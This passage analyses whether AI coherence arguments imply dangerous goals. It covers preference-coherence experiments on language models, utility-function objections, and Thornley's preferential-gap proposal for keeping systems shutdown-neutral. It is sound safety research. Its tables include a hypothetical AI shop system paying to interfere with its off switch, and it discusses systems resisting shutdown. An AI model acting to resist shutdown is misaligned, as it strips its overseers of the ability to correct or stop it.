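*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested whether language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. The researchers repeatedly asked models to choose between two described outcomes, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers, allowing for some random variation. In larger models, the utilities fitted the answers better and preference cycles were rarer.

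This supports the prediction that capability and coherence increase together, but the method gives little evidence about Completeness, the axiom that Thornley disputes, because the models had to choose one of the two outcomes. A model with a preferential gap would also have to pick one, and if it picked each half the time, it would look indifferent. Only a further test with a small charge could distinguish a preferential gap from indifference.

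The order of the options also affected the answers. The researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the results, so a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. This is a sensible way to find an underlying preference, but it can hide the fact that a seller who controlled the order could steer such a model towards whichever option he liked.

Even if the trend is real, nobody in the study traded with the models or took anything from them. Larger models may be more consistent because they understand the questions better. We therefore can't conclude that losses made them coherent, or that the trend will continue until no exploitable preferences remain.

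Developers could train a model to be coherent directly, without waiting for losses. They could calculate the bookmaker's guaranteed profit from the model's stated probabilities alone and use it as a penalty in training. Even a bet that nobody would ever have offered would then affect the model's score, as the first two conditions for a forecast require.

Training a model directly for coherence risks making its answers uninformative, as happened in half of the runs in Dragonevskiy's small experiment until the training also penalised poor calibration. A model that gives every yes-or-no question a probability of 0.5 is coherent, as long as the questions are unrelated. Direct training could therefore make coherence common for reasons that have little to do with exploitation or good judgement. It would also target credences, and coherent credences don't by themselves give a model coherent preferences,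 let alone dangerous ones.

### Why coherence does not establish a dangerous goal

An AI system that avoided all four costs might still be harmless, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection to arguments from coherence to danger, and Bales uses it against Informativeness.

Grace illustrates the objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. We can give a utility to each complete history of the world:

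> U(history) = 1 if the creature always does in it what it would in fact do at that point, and 0 otherwise

The creature is certain to get a utility of 1 by twitching as it does, and no behaviour could get it more, so it is a perfect expected utility maximiser. The same formula works for a rock, a thermostat or a system that always picks the option labelled "A".

Even an apparent money pump can be explained as an agent getting what it wants. In an example from Bales, an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, a penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a penny to get the apple back. If it wanted a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, it got everything it wanted for three pennies. Similarly, Grace points out that a tourist who pays to fly to Paris and pays again to fly home hasn't lost anything to the airline.

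Saying that a system maximises expected utility doesn't rule out any behaviour unless we also say something about its utilities. Bales adds that we need to say something about its probabilities too. If we can give an agent any beliefs we like, we can explain strange behaviour even when we know what it wants.

Grace has two replies. First, a forecast is about what is likely, and few development processes would produce a coherent system that wants only a particular series of twitches, even though such a system is possible. Second, we can't choose an agent's preferences for it. Two couples may be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the view and the other arguing about whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict. Similarly, a system whose internal workings conflict will be under pressure to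 change, even if an observer could invent a utility function that fits everything it has done so far.

This answers the claim that coherence has no effect on behaviour, but only if something inside the system counts as a preference. Grace accepts that this isn't obvious.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. One such connection is how useful it is to describe the behaviour as pursuing a goal. "It is trying to win" predicts thousands of a chess program's moves in five words. The twitching creature's utility function is useless for prediction because we would have to know every twitch before writing it down.

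### Restricting utility to outcomes and resources

A more common reply is to limit what the utilities can be about. If a system cares only about what it ends up with, we can no longer justify a circle of trades by supposing that it values the trading itself.

Arbital gives the example of Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange:

| Trade | Apples | Oranges |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 1 |
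| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice ends up with the same number of oranges as before and three fewer apples. If she cares only about the fruit she has at the end, and likes apples at all, she should have refused to trade, however many apples she thinks an orange is worth.

The argument also works when the agent doesn't value the resource for its own sake. A hospital administrator who cares only about saving lives can spend his budget in three ways. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and a hygiene course costs $10,000 and is expected to save 100. If he pays for the transplant and can't afford the other two, he saves one life when he could have expected to save 103 for $110,000. To avoid mistakes like this, he has to act roughly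 as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he has no price in mind, at least when each item is small compared with his budget.

In both examples, the system loses by following a dominated plan, and the loss is measured in outcomes. It doesn't require a bookmaker or anyone else who gains from the mistake. Training is also most likely to correct this kind of loss, because a system that wastes resources gets worse results on almost any task graded by outcome.

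But the reply assumes that the system cares about outcomes, and no coherence theorem proves that it does. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, for example, assumes that only the final state has value. Support for that assumption has to come from how people build AI systems. Developers want systems that finish projects and make money, and often train them by rewarding results. That may be a good reason to expect systems that care about outcomes, but it is a claim about engineering and business, which someone could reject without making a mathematical mistake. A developer might reward a system for following a procedure, or for leaving certain decisions to people, even when doing otherwise would have led to a better result.

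Caring about outcomes isn't enough to make an AI dangerous either. Bales notes that the usual argument for resource-seeking works best for a goal with a broad scope, such as winning as many games of chess as possible, anywhere and at any time. A robot with that goal could always use another computer and another year. A robot whose only goal is to win its current game has little use for another year and no reason to mind being switched off when the game ends. Both robots can satisfy all four axioms. To predict that an advanced system will resist shutdown, we therefore need evidence about the content and scope of its goals and whether it plans well enough to pursue them, which would help much more than evidence that nobody can money-pump it.

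### What incomplete preferences would allow

Completeness matters more directly to shutdown than the other axioms do. An AI system with complete preferences must prefer shutting down now, prefer running for longer, or be indifferent between the two. If it prefers running for longer, it has a reason to interfere with the off switch, and if it prefers shutting down, it has a reason to get someone to press the switch. Indifference would give it neither reason, but any small bonus for either option would break the tie.

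Thornley proposes a preferential gap instead. The system would have preferences between outcomes in which it shuts down at the same time, but lack a preference between outcomes in which it shuts down at different times. Unlike indifference, a preferential gap can remain when one of the two outcomes is made slightly better.

Suppose an AI system runs a shop and will operate until midnight unless the owner switches it off at noon. It can pay $10 to interfere with the switch and make an early shutdown less likely.

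| Choice | Profit if it stops at noon | Profit if it stops at midnight | Chance of running until midnight | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | $100 | $300 | 50% | $200 |
| Pay $10 to interfere | $90 | $290 | 90% | $270 |

A system that maximised average profit would pay $10 to interfere with the switch. A system of the kind Thornley has in mind would compare the choices separately for each shutdown time. Interfering leaves it with $10 less whether it stops at noon or at midnight, and because it has no preference between those times, a better chance of midnight doesn't make up for the loss. So it leaves the switch alone. It can still run the shop well, because it prefers more profit to less for any given shutdown time.

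If gaps always led to losses, this design might not last. The owner, or the system itself, would have a reason to fill the gaps, and the system would then weigh running until midnight against other things it wants. The dispute about money pumps for Completeness therefore matters here. If Thornley is right, a system can keep its gaps and still avoid the losses by following his policy or Petersen's more general rule. The shutdown proposal then requires only that such a policy is practical for a system to follow, and that nothing else in its training removes the gaps.

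That last condition could be hard to meet. If developers train the system on total profit, and it earns more on days when it runs until midnight, training may teach it to prefer midnight without any money pump. The comparison in the table also leaves out cases where interfering with the switch costs nothing. The system would then do equally well at each shutdown time whether or not it interfered, so its preferences would permit it to interfere. And a system that has already chosen a plan lasting until midnight may act as though it preferred midnight, which is the worry one reader raised about Petersen's rule.
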